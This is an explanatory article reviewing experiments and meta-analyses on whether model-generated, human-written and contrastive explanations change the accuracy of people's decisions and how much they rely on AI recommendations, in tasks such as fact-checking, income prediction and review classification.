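# How model-generated, human-written and contrastive explanations change people's decisions

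## What are the types of explanation, and how is their effect on a decision measured?

AI decision support is software that recommends an answer to a person, who then makes the decision. For example, it may suggest a treatment to a doctor, a verdict on a claim to a fact-checker, or a reading of a contract clause to a lawyer. Many of these systems also give a reason for the recommended answer, which is what "explanation" means here. The practice dates back to the expert systems of the 1980s. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, linked its revival to evidence that ethical concerns and a lack of trust were keeping people away from AI applications.

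The hope is that explanations help people tell good recommendations from bad ones, rather than just increase trust, since a reader who trusts every recommendation will also accept the wrong ones. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) described the assumption behind this hope, which is that a correct answer should come with a sensible reason, and a wrong answer with a reason that looks illogical, contradicts itself or clashes with what the reader already knows. Researchers test this by giving people the same decisions with different explanations. In the control condition, called recommendation only, people see the AI's answer, sometimes with its confidence, but no reason. Some experiments lack this condition, so they can't separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the answer.

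### One claim, five explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge factual claims. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Suppose an AI system recommends "true". The table shows five explanations that could accompany that answer. The language model's paragraph and the pair of arguments condense text that GPT-3.5 wrote for the study; the other three are invented.

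| Explanation | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | An encyclopedia passage with "Voyager 2", "only spacecraft" and "14 known moons" in colour |
| A language model's paragraph | Voyager 2 flew past Neptune on 25 August 1989 and remains the only visitor. Neptune has 14 known moons. The claim is true. |
| A person's paragraph | I went through the missions and Voyager 2 is the only one that got there. Fourteen moons is more than thirteen, so this is true. |
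| Arguments for both answers | True: as in the language model's paragraph. False: there are proposals for an orbiter and a flyby, so more than one spacecraft has visited, and 14 moons contradicts "more than 13". |
| A comparison | True rather than false, because the other missions are only proposals, and a proposed spacecraft has not visited anything. |

The argument for "false" is real model output. The researchers instructed the model to explain why the claim is false, and its explanation counted proposals as visits and got the arithmetic wrong.

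A model-generated explanation is a reason that software produces, either as highlighted or weighted inputs or as text from a language model. For highlights, the software gives each word an importance score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute this score, such as deleting a word and measuring how much the model's output changes. For text, some systems choose the answer and then write the reason, others write the reason first, and others produce both together. A human-written explanation is a reason that a person composes or marks up, whether or not the reader knows that a person did so.

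The first three rows of the table are one-sided explanations, which support only the recommended answer. The last two are contrastive explanations, which set one answer against another. A two-sided contrastive explanation gives separate arguments for each of two answers, shown together, while a comparative one gives a single account of why one answer is better than another. Papers also call one-sided explanations "unilateral", "non-contrastive" or "Explain-Top-1". The term "contrastive" is more confusing, because Si and colleagues use it for two-sided explanations, whereas *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) uses it for comparative ones.

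### Author, label and form

Three properties of an explanation can vary independently: who produced it, who the reader thinks produced it, and whether it is one-sided or contrastive. In practice they often vary together or are hard to separate. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran a nutrition experiment with a simulated AI. They designed its explanations, decided in advance where it would err, and presented all of this to participants as an AI's output. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had a language model write explanations, then lightly edited them by hand to make their structure and length similar. This makes the comparison between conditions fairer, but the text is no longer purely the model's.

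A researcher who compares a model's highlights with a person's paragraph cannot tell whether the author or the format affected the reader's decision, because both differ. Measuring the effect of authorship alone requires a model's text and a person's text in the same format. To measure the effect of who readers believe wrote the explanation, the researcher needs to give all of them the same text, labeled "AI" for half and "expert" for the other half.

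Explanations also differ in whether they give the reader a recommendation. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the one-sided paragraph contained the model's verdict, while the two-sided version contained two arguments and no verdict. If the groups then decide differently, the cause may be the second argument or the missing recommendation.

### Fact and foil

Contrastive explanation is an idea from philosophy. Peter Lipton used "fact" for the event that someone wants explained and "foil" for the alternative, and Miller's survey brought these terms to the attention of AI researchers. On Miller's account, people ask why P happened instead of Q, often without mentioning Q. The foil determines which causes are relevant. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) gives the example of leaves that turn yellow in November. Someone may ask why they turn yellow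 in November rather than January, or why they turn yellow rather than blue, and the season explains only the first.

Lipton's work also gives a reason to separate two-sided from comparative explanations. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) reports that he held "why P rather than Q?" to be a different question from "why P and not Q?". The second calls for an explanation of P and another of not-Q, while the first calls only for the relevant difference between them, which is usually easier to give. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) applies similar reasoning to software that draws conclusions from arguments, and holds that simply pairing an explanation of the fact with one of the foil adds nothing meaningful to the two taken separately. This is a point about logical content, so the pair might still help a reader, for instance by showing that the case for the wrong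 answer is weak. Only an experiment can settle whether it does.

Someone also has to choose the foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had people pick the best of seven exercises for fictional characters such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends Pilates. The one-sided explanation covers the intensity of Pilates, Natalie's goals and her liking for indoor group activities. The comparative explanation uses resistance training as the foil because a model of lay people's choices predicts that many would pick it. It says resistance training may build more muscle, then discusses only flexibility, where Pilates is better. The researchers expected this narrower explanation to teach people more. They call the AI's suggestion the "fact" even when it is wrong.

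### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would alter the outcome. An example for the Neptune claim would be "If the passages had recorded a visit by a second spacecraft, the system's answer would have been 'false'." A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes for the same input. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues note that people often conflate the two types, and that the distinction is less clear in tasks with only two answers.

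If the only answers are "true" and "false", any change that rules out "true" must produce "false", so the evidence that separates the two answers is the same evidence whose alteration would flip the result. With seven exercises, this no longer holds, because the smallest change to Natalie's profile that rules out Pilates might lead to swimming when the reader was wondering about resistance training. The reader's foil is usually one particular alternative, narrower than "anything else". *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which is a fine answer if the foil is drinking nothing but useless if the foil is drinking tea.

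The terms "contrastive" and "counterfactual" can be confusing. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) uses "counterfactual" for a contrast with a foil that did not happen, as opposed to a contrast between two things that both happened.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, while a faithful explanation accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, using the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, this may be the worst outcome. The language model's paragraph about Neptune reads well, but it doesn't show that the moon count affected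 the model's answer. A human-written explanation normally has no connection to the model's computation.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated this with a thought experiment about a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Readers would find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, and would therefore make better decisions.

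To test faithfulness, researchers delete the highlighted words and check whether the model's confidence falls, or they insert a word that changes the answer and check whether the written explanation mentions it. Sun treats all such tests as proxies, because nobody can observe the model's true reasoning directly. In Sun's experiments, training a model to do better on one test of its step-by-step reasoning did not consistently improve its results on others. Experiments on decisions measure whether the explanation helps a person achieve a goal, a third property that Sun calls utility.

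### What researchers measure

Accuracy is the share of a person's final decisions that are correct. Reliance is the share that match the AI's recommendation, right or wrong. Overreliance means following the recommendation when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

Someone who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone, as Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues point out, so agreement does not prove that the recommendation caused the mistake. One way to address this is to ask for an answer both before and after the advice. Researchers can then count how often people correct a wrong first answer after correct advice, and how often they keep a right first answer despite wrong advice. However, committing to an answer first affects how willingly people accept the advice, so the result may not apply to someone who sees the recommendation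 straight away.

The response options also affect what a study measures. Warren and colleagues first asked test participants whether each claim was true or false, but participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. For the main experiment, with 208 participants, they changed the options to "Use AI Prediction" and "Do more research". Choosing more research means declining to rely on the AI for now, not judging it wrong, so these results are not directly comparable with accuracy on a true-or-false question.

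Measuring decision time can show a benefit that accuracy doesn't. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who read the model's explanation were about as accurate as people who read retrieved encyclopedia passages (74% and 73%), but they took 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 for the others. Later unaided skill is a person's accuracy when the AI is no longer available. In the exercise study, participants completed five tasks alone, 14 in their assigned condition and five more alone. The researchers compared scores on the final five after adjusting for scores on the first five. This measures learning within one session, but not how long it lasts.

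Finally, researchers ask people to rate how far they trust the AI or how helpful they found it. These ratings are easy to collect, but they cannot replace measuring decisions, as the nutrition experiment shows. Participants judged whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given level, with a recommendation from the simulated AI. For half of the meals, the explanation was a list of ingredients the AI had recognised; for the other half, it was four pictures of meals the AI considered similar. The 65 people who saw both kinds gave the ingredient lists higher trust ratings (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5), and 63% preferred them. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the pictures. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment, with the same main results.

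In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give a reason for such gaps. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is an action that people also take to save time or reduce their workload. Someone may follow a system they only half trust because checking it is tedious.

### How gains and losses combine

A single formula connects these outcomes. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the person's accuracy when the AI is right, and w the person's accuracy when the AI is wrong. Then:

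total accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Take an invented case of 100 true-or-false decisions in which the AI is right 80 times.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when the AI is right (80 cases) | 64 (r = 80%) | 68 (r = 85%) |
| Correct decisions when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 10 (w = 50%) | 6 (w = 30%) |
| Total correct | 74 | 74 |
| Underreliance | 20% | 15% |
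| Overreliance | 50% | 70% |
| Decisions that match the AI | 74 | 82 |

The explanation raised reliance, but total accuracy does not show this because the person gained four correct decisions and lost four others. The gains and losses cancel only at this error rate. Neither column reaches complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, because the AI alone would have scored 80.

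Overreliance is 1 − w when there are only two possible answers. If there are more, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one, so researchers have to count overreliance separately.

In the study by Si and colleagues, the model's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims. With one-sided explanations, r was 87% and w was 35%. The formula then gives a total of about 76%, close to the 74% they measured. With two-sided explanations, r was 73% and w was 56%, which gives about 69% at the same model accuracy. People who saw no AI output scored 61% on the claims the model got right and 49% on the claims it got wrong. The claims it got wrong were probably harder for everyone, so a gap between r and w does not by itself show overreliance.

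## Does a model-generated explanation change decisions more than the recommendation alone?

A recommendation from a reasonably accurate AI usually improves people's decisions. Adding a model-generated explanation changes the accuracy of those decisions very little, whether the explanation is a rule, a set of weighted inputs or a paragraph from a language model. It is less clear whether the explanation makes people follow the AI more often, and two experiments from 2026 had conflicting results.

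### Rules, highlights and examples

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) compared decisions made with no AI, with a recommendation only, and with a recommendation and an explanation. The 300 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each judged 50 short profiles. Half of the participants judged whether a person in US census data had a high or a low income, and the other half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Each of the two possible answers was correct for half of the profiles, so guessing would score 50%. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

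The explanation was an "anchor", a rule that lists a few facts that are enough to determine the prediction. An invented example is "married and with a graduate degree, therefore high income". If this rule is an anchor, changing the person's age or occupation does not change the prediction.

In the income task, where the AI was right 84% of the time, people did better with the recommendation than without it. Adding the anchor explanation brought no reliable further improvement (p = 0.28, meaning a gap at least this large would arise 28% of the time if the explanation had no effect). In the reoffending task, the AI was right 69% of the time and people on their own 64%, and neither the recommendation nor the explanation reliably changed people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but the explanation did not increase this difference. It also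 had no reliable effect on how often they followed the AI overall, how confident they were or how long they took.

On the income task, people with an explanation did better than people with no AI (p < 0.001). Without the recommendation-only condition, the researchers could have credited this gain to the explanation. They suggest that two earlier studies may have found a benefit from explanations because they used food photographs and possibly fake hotel reviews, which are more intuitive to judge than a table of personal details.

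With 50 people in each group, Alufaisan and colleagues could expect to detect a medium-sized effect but might miss a small one. A meta-analysis is more likely to detect a small effect because it pools the results of many experiments. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found 393 records but could use only nine articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, used 27. Both excluded experiments in which the same people went through several conditions, because practice in one condition could affect how they did in the next.

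Both report effects as standardised mean differences, which are the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 9 | 27 |
| Explanation compared with recommendation only | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Explanation compared with no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |

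Individual scores in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. On that scale, Haag's effect of 0.09 equals one percentage point of accuracy, while the combined effect of recommendation and explanation equals about six.

Even one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, considering, for example, whether researchers reported how they assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards. Adding an explanation to the recommendation had a benefit of 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference, although Haag compared only weighted inputs, counterfactuals and similar examples.

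The average effect could be near zero because some explanations help a lot and others do a lot of harm. From the nine articles, Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74, a range wide enough to allow this. Haag's larger sample makes such a mix less likely. When he removed five outlying comparisons, most of the disagreement between studies disappeared and the average stayed at 0.10. But these effects are on accuracy, which can stay the same even if explanations make people agree with the AI more often both when it is right and when it is wrong.

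Another problem with the earlier review is that Schemmer and colleagues counted displays of the AI's confidence or certainty as explanations. Three of the nine articles they reviewed included such a display. A percentage alone gives no reason for the answer, so their estimates are not purely about explanations.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result, and neither did whether it displayed its confidence.

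This is weaker evidence about explanations than the two meta-analyses provide, because the experiments also differed in task, participants and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of an explanation depends on other features, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this. They still suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

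Vaccaro and colleagues illustrated the point with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation has to make up for knowledge that the reader lacks, which is hard to do with a list of important inputs.

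*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to this review, argues that experiments should give people the means to learn and adapt how they work with an AI, and should test whether they do. Such learning may well matter over weeks of use. Within a single session, feedback alone does not seem to make explanations useful, since participants in the study by Alufaisan and colleagues received feedback 50 times and still didn't benefit from the explanations.

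### Paragraphs from a language model

The meta-analyses provide little evidence about the explanations people now see most often, which are fluent paragraphs written by language models. Schemmer and colleagues finished their search in February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and Haag included only articles on weighted inputs, counterfactuals or examples. A fluent paragraph might affect decisions differently because it is easier to read than a list of weights and can connect the facts into an argument.

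Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this directly in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Three of them had worked on the 2021 experiment, and the new study kept much of its design, including the census data and the feedback after each decision. In a second task, participants used details such as study time, absences, health and the parents' education to predict whether a secondary-school student had passed a course. Predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o were correct for 72–76% of the income profiles and 67–69% of the students.

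The 320 participants saw one of four versions:

- the prediction alone
- the prediction with a neutrally worded explanation
- the prediction with a somewhat persuasive explanation
- the prediction with an extremely persuasive explanation

The researchers produced the three kinds of text by changing only the last instruction in the prompt, and kept only the cases where the model gave the same answer each time. The three kinds were similar in average length and reading difficulty. The most persuasive texts also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the texts differed in more than persuasiveness.

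Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive text would raise reliance, lower accuracy and weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Neither accuracy (p = 0.44) nor its link with confidence differed reliably between the four versions. Reliance did differ (p = 0.03), but not in the order they had expected. People followed the AI more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The somewhat persuasive version came close to a reliable difference (p < 0.09), and reliance appeared to taper off with the extreme version, perhaps because readers did not find it convincing. A plain, reasonable-sounding explanation was apparently enough to raise reliance, and more persuasive wording did not raise it further.

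With the prediction alone, participants were fairly good at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and followed the right ones noticeably more often. With explanations, their reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. This comparison of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, meaning it was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it heavily.

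With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accuracy would rise if people's reliance on its right and wrong predictions increased equally. If they became 5 percentage points more likely to follow it in either case, they would gain 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points of accuracy and lose 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, for a net gain of 2. The extra correct decisions and extra mistakes would cancel out only if reliance on wrong predictions rose more than twice as much as reliance on right ones.

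An experiment of this size would usually miss a 2-point gain in accuracy. Each person made only 20 decisions, so chance alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the difference between two groups of 80 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The result therefore rules out a large effect on accuracy, but not a small gain or loss.

Two further exploratory results count against persuasive text. People took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive version, though times varied a lot between individuals. The timer started only after the whole explanation had appeared, word by word, so these times leave out any reading people did while it was appearing. Fewer people also beat the AI's accuracy with persuasive text (18 and 19 out of 80 in the two persuasive groups) than with the prediction alone (24) or the neutral text (25). That difference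 was not statistically significant, and beating the AI over 20 decisions is partly luck.

The 2021 experiment used nearly the same income task, but explained the AI's recommendations with anchors instead of paragraphs. The anchors did not make people follow the AI more often, whereas the paragraphs did. Prose may be more convincing than a rule, but the AI's accuracy and the pool of participants also changed between the two experiments. Martens and colleagues (2025), cited by Marusich and colleagues, used a language model to turn the technical output of explanation software into stories. Around nine in ten general users found the stories more convincing than the raw output, and people who read them understood the model's reasoning better, but they did not agree with its decisions any more or less often.

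GPT-4o was an old model when the paper appeared. Marusich and colleagues ran the same prompts through newer models and compared the predictions and texts. They did not expect people to respond very differently, but they have not tested this on people.

### Fact-checking with the documents at hand

Warren and colleagues found a different result for reliance. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites with help from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized model that anyone can download and run. The researchers picked the claims so that the model was right on half of them. Everyone saw the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict.

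One group also received an explanation of the verdict, and another received an explanation of the model's uncertainty. In place of an explanation, the third group saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The model classified this as false, with 31% certainty. According to the verdict explanation, the claim came from a misrepresented quotation, and the original said that a windmill on a good site generates that much energy in three years or less. The uncertainty explanation listed phrases from the documents and whether each raised or lowered the model's certainty. Some participants found uncertainty explanations confusing, and the windmill example shows why, because it cites overlapping parts of the same sentence as reasons for both more and less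 certainty.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues concluded that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can check the evidence.

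The verdict explanation is the closer match to the paragraphs in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, and its effects are in the same direction as theirs. People who saw it used right predictions about 3 points more often and wrong ones about 4 points more often than the group without an explanation. These estimates are rough because each participant saw only four wrong predictions. Even before accounting for each person making several decisions, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A real increase in overreliance of 10 points would fit the data, and so would a small decrease. Part of the apparent conflict between the two experiments may therefore be noise.

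If the conflict is real, access to evidence could account for it. Participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and only three people never opened one. Participants who saw no explanation opened more documents, which may have made up for not having one. Some participants described checking the explanations against the documents, and one wrote: "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

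Participants in Marusich and colleagues' study also had evidence, since they saw the same profile as the model. But they could not tell for certain from a student's absences and health whether that student had passed, whereas a document can settle whether someone misquoted a professor. The relevant difference may therefore be whether a reader can verify the answer, in which case showing the model's inputs would not be enough.

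Warren and colleagues cannot confirm this from their own data, because every group had the documents. To test it, researchers would need to give some people an explanation, some the documents, some both and some neither. If the documents protect people from overreliance, the explanation should increase overreliance only among those without them.

The control conditions also differed. Marusich and colleagues showed their control group only a prediction. Warren and colleagues gave theirs a percentage and a sentence where the explanation would have been, and participants in that group still said they had used the "AI explanation" in 34% of their decisions. If a little text next to an answer makes it look better supported, both sides of Warren and colleagues' comparison had that advantage, and the effect of a fuller explanation would look smaller. This is plausible because neutral text had the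 clearest effect in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, but neither experiment tested it.

The percentage showing the AI's certainty is a less likely reason that the control group recognised mistakes as well as the other groups did. It did influence people. Without an explanation, they used the AI's prediction 64% of the time when its certainty was above 50%, and 44% of the time when it was below. But the researchers had made high and low certainty equally common among right and wrong predictions, so following the percentage could not have helped anyone recognise a mistake.

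The choice people faced may also matter. People who doubted the AI's verdict on a claim could ask for more research, but those who doubted its prediction about a student had to choose the opposite answer. An explanation is more likely to change a decision that the reader can't postpone. The fact-checking AI was also wrong half the time, so participants probably had more reason to doubt it than a model that was right in 70% of cases.

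### Sources, inconsistencies and visible reasoning

Warren and colleagues contrast their result with *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which they cite as one of two studies suggesting that explanations lead to overreliance. In that experiment, people answered questions with the help of a language model. When the model's responses listed sources, people overrelied on it less and were more confident in their own answers, although they clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time.

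Because there were so few clicks, Warren and colleagues suspect that the credibility of the listed sources had more effect than their contents. The contents may still have had some effect, because Kim and colleagues had checked that the sources were accurate, so anyone who clicked would have found correct information. Sources listed by a commercial chatbot are not guaranteed to be accurate. Warren and colleagues placed the documents inside the task, which led 64% of people to open both for every claim.

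Warren and colleagues also draw on Kim's work for the idea that visible inconsistencies can reduce overreliance. Their own participants said that when an explanation didn't match the documents, they took it as a sign that the verdict might be wrong. An explanation can help in this way only if readers can see its flaws. A polished paragraph that misuses a long or technical document would be much harder to catch, and Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation could be highly persuasive.

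Many language models can also display step-by-step reasoning, which Sun treats as a separate form of explanation. Marusich and colleagues instead tested paragraphs in which GPT-4o was instructed to give its answer first and then justify it. Reasoning that precedes the answer could expose a false step or an unresolved doubt that a tidy justification would leave out. It could also be so long that people skim it and treat its length as a sign of care. It is hard to predict which would happen from the effect of a short justification on reliance.

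## Do human-written explanations lead to better decisions than model-generated ones?

Readers tend to prefer human-written explanations, but two experiments that compared them directly with model-generated ones found no reliable difference in the accuracy of people's decisions. This comparison could help show why model-generated explanations add so little to a recommendation. Model-generated explanations may be poor, for instance because they highlight words that have no obvious bearing on the answer. In that case, a person who understands the task should be able to write more useful ones. Or any convincing argument for a recommendation may also make people accept it when it is wrong, in which case better writing would not help and might make the problem worse.

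### Replacing the software's highlights with a person's

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help a person and an AI achieve complementary performance. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers and analysed data from about 100 people in each condition. In the earlier studies they reviewed, explanations had made people more accurate, but the AI was much better at the task than they were. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, for example, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87%, so relying on the AI alone would have produced more accurate decisions. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had more chance to correct the other's mistakes.

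Each participant either judged whether beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. Participants learned after each decision whether they were right, and earned money for each correct answer. Those judging reviews also earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

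| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| AI's accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People's accuracy alone, in pilot tests | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Source of one-sided explanations | Software | Software | Person |
| Source of two-sided explanations | Software | Software | Person |
| Source of adaptive explanations | Software or person | Software or person | Person |

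An adaptive explanation is one-sided when the AI is confident and two-sided when it is not. The adaptive condition was the only one in which the researchers used both human-written and model-generated explanations for the same task (table).

The software's explanations came from LIME, a widely used program that estimates how much each word contributed to an AI's answer. LIME highlighted several short phrases in each review. For the human version, one of the researchers chose a short, convincing passage in favour of "positive" and another in favour of "negative". Bansal and colleagues added these explanations, which they call expert-generated, because highlights that made no intuitive sense had confused participants in a pilot study. They also wanted to see what the best possible highlights would achieve.

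Replacing the software's highlights with the researcher's did not reliably change accuracy on the beer reviews (p = 0.19) or the book reviews (p = 0.43). The small differences went in opposite directions in the two tasks.

On the beer reviews, the observed difference was about 1 percentage point. Individual scores in two of the other groups had standard deviations of 5 and 6 points. If scores varied about as much in the adaptive groups, the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so an advantage of more than 3 points for either source is unlikely.

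However, the researcher had no special expertise in beer or books, and chose passages that would be convincing. Someone who wanted to help readers catch the AI's mistakes might have chosen differently. The researcher also marked one continuous passage for each side, while LIME marked scattered phrases, so the explanations differed in format as well as source.

The law-school questions could have provided a better test, because they require reasoning that highlights cannot show. But Bansal and colleagues found no software that could write reasonable explanations for them, so they used only human-written ones. Language models can now write such explanations, so researchers could run this comparison.

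### One-sided, two-sided and adaptive explanations

The idea for adaptive explanations came from the pilot study, in which three groups of 50 people judged beer reviews with help from a simpler AI. One-sided explanations made people slightly more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, compared with seeing only its answer and confidence. Two-sided explanations had a similar but weaker effect, presumably because they drew attention to evidence for the other answer. Since an AI is usually wrong more often when it is less confident, Bansal and colleagues decided to show both sides only when its confidence was low.

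For example, the AI classified a negative book review as positive with 62.7% confidence. In the human version of the adaptive condition, participants saw the most positive sentence highlighted in the colour of the "positive" button and the most negative sentence in the colour of the "negative" button. If the AI had been more confident, they would have seen only the positive sentence highlighted.

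The researchers set the threshold at the AI's median confidence, about 89%, so that half of the reviews, 25 in each task, had a two-sided explanation. In both review tasks, those 25 included seven of the AI's eight mistakes. Only one wrong answer per task had a one-sided explanation, so the study provides almost no evidence about how human and machine highlights compare in such cases.

For the law-school questions, a researcher condensed the preparation book's explanation of each correct answer to at most two sentences. The book did not defend the wrong options, so the researchers wrote an argument for each, in the same tone and at about the same length. Participants had to answer two screening questions correctly, and only 35% of the recruits passed and finished the task, so these results come from a fairly capable group.

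On the beer reviews in the main experiment, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw a one-sided explanation scored 88%. In all three tasks, people and the AI together outperformed either alone, which is called complementary performance, with or without an explanation. No type of explanation reliably improved on showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

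| Comparison (p-values) | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation and confidence only | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| One-sided and two-sided explanation | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive explanation and confidence only | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.87 |

As in the pilot study, these averages combined opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, one-sided explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Humans wrote the explanations for the law-school questions, so human authorship did not prevent overreliance. A clear two-sentence argument for a wrong option may be enough to persuade a reader to accept it.

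A person can become much worse at catching the AI's errors without a visible change in overall accuracy, because the AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw one-sided explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes in this task were easy to recognise, which taught participants to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in this task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for the beer reviews and 11% for the law-school questions. One wrote that they had stopped taking its advice after getting two answers wrong.

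Adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but did not make them more accurate overall. On the reviews, the AI was right in 18 of the 25 cases where it was less confident. If people become 10 percentage points less likely to agree with it in all 25, they lose 1.8 correct decisions and gain only 0.7. To benefit, they would have to doubt the AI more mainly when it is wrong, and seeing both sides does not guarantee that. On a law-school question with four options, someone who rejects the AI's answer still has to find the right one. Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off with two-sided explanations in fact-checking.

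### Explanations from ordinary people

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, collected explanations from ordinary people and then compared them with software-generated ones. The task was reading comprehension, and each question came with a passage of 125 to 175 words that contained the answer. One question was about the upper range of annual fees for pupils who do not board at private schools in the UK. The passage gave £21,000 for day pupils and £27,000 for boarders.

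In the first stage, 40 people answered four questions each and explained why their answers were correct, either by highlighting the passage or by writing a short text. This produced 74 sets of highlights and 82 texts, 156 explanations in all. The researchers sorted the texts into four categories:

- 60 copied, paraphrased or pointed to part of the passage
- 6 clarified something confusing or contrasted the answer with a wrong one
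- 9 defended a wrong answer that came from a misunderstanding
- 7 were irrelevant or incomplete

Without being asked for a comparison, one person explained the £21,000 answer by pointing out that the higher figure was for boarders. Such comparative explanations were rare here, even though Miller's survey found that people usually have a contrast in mind when they want something explained. The task may be the reason, since the easiest way to justify an answer that a passage states outright is to point to the sentence.

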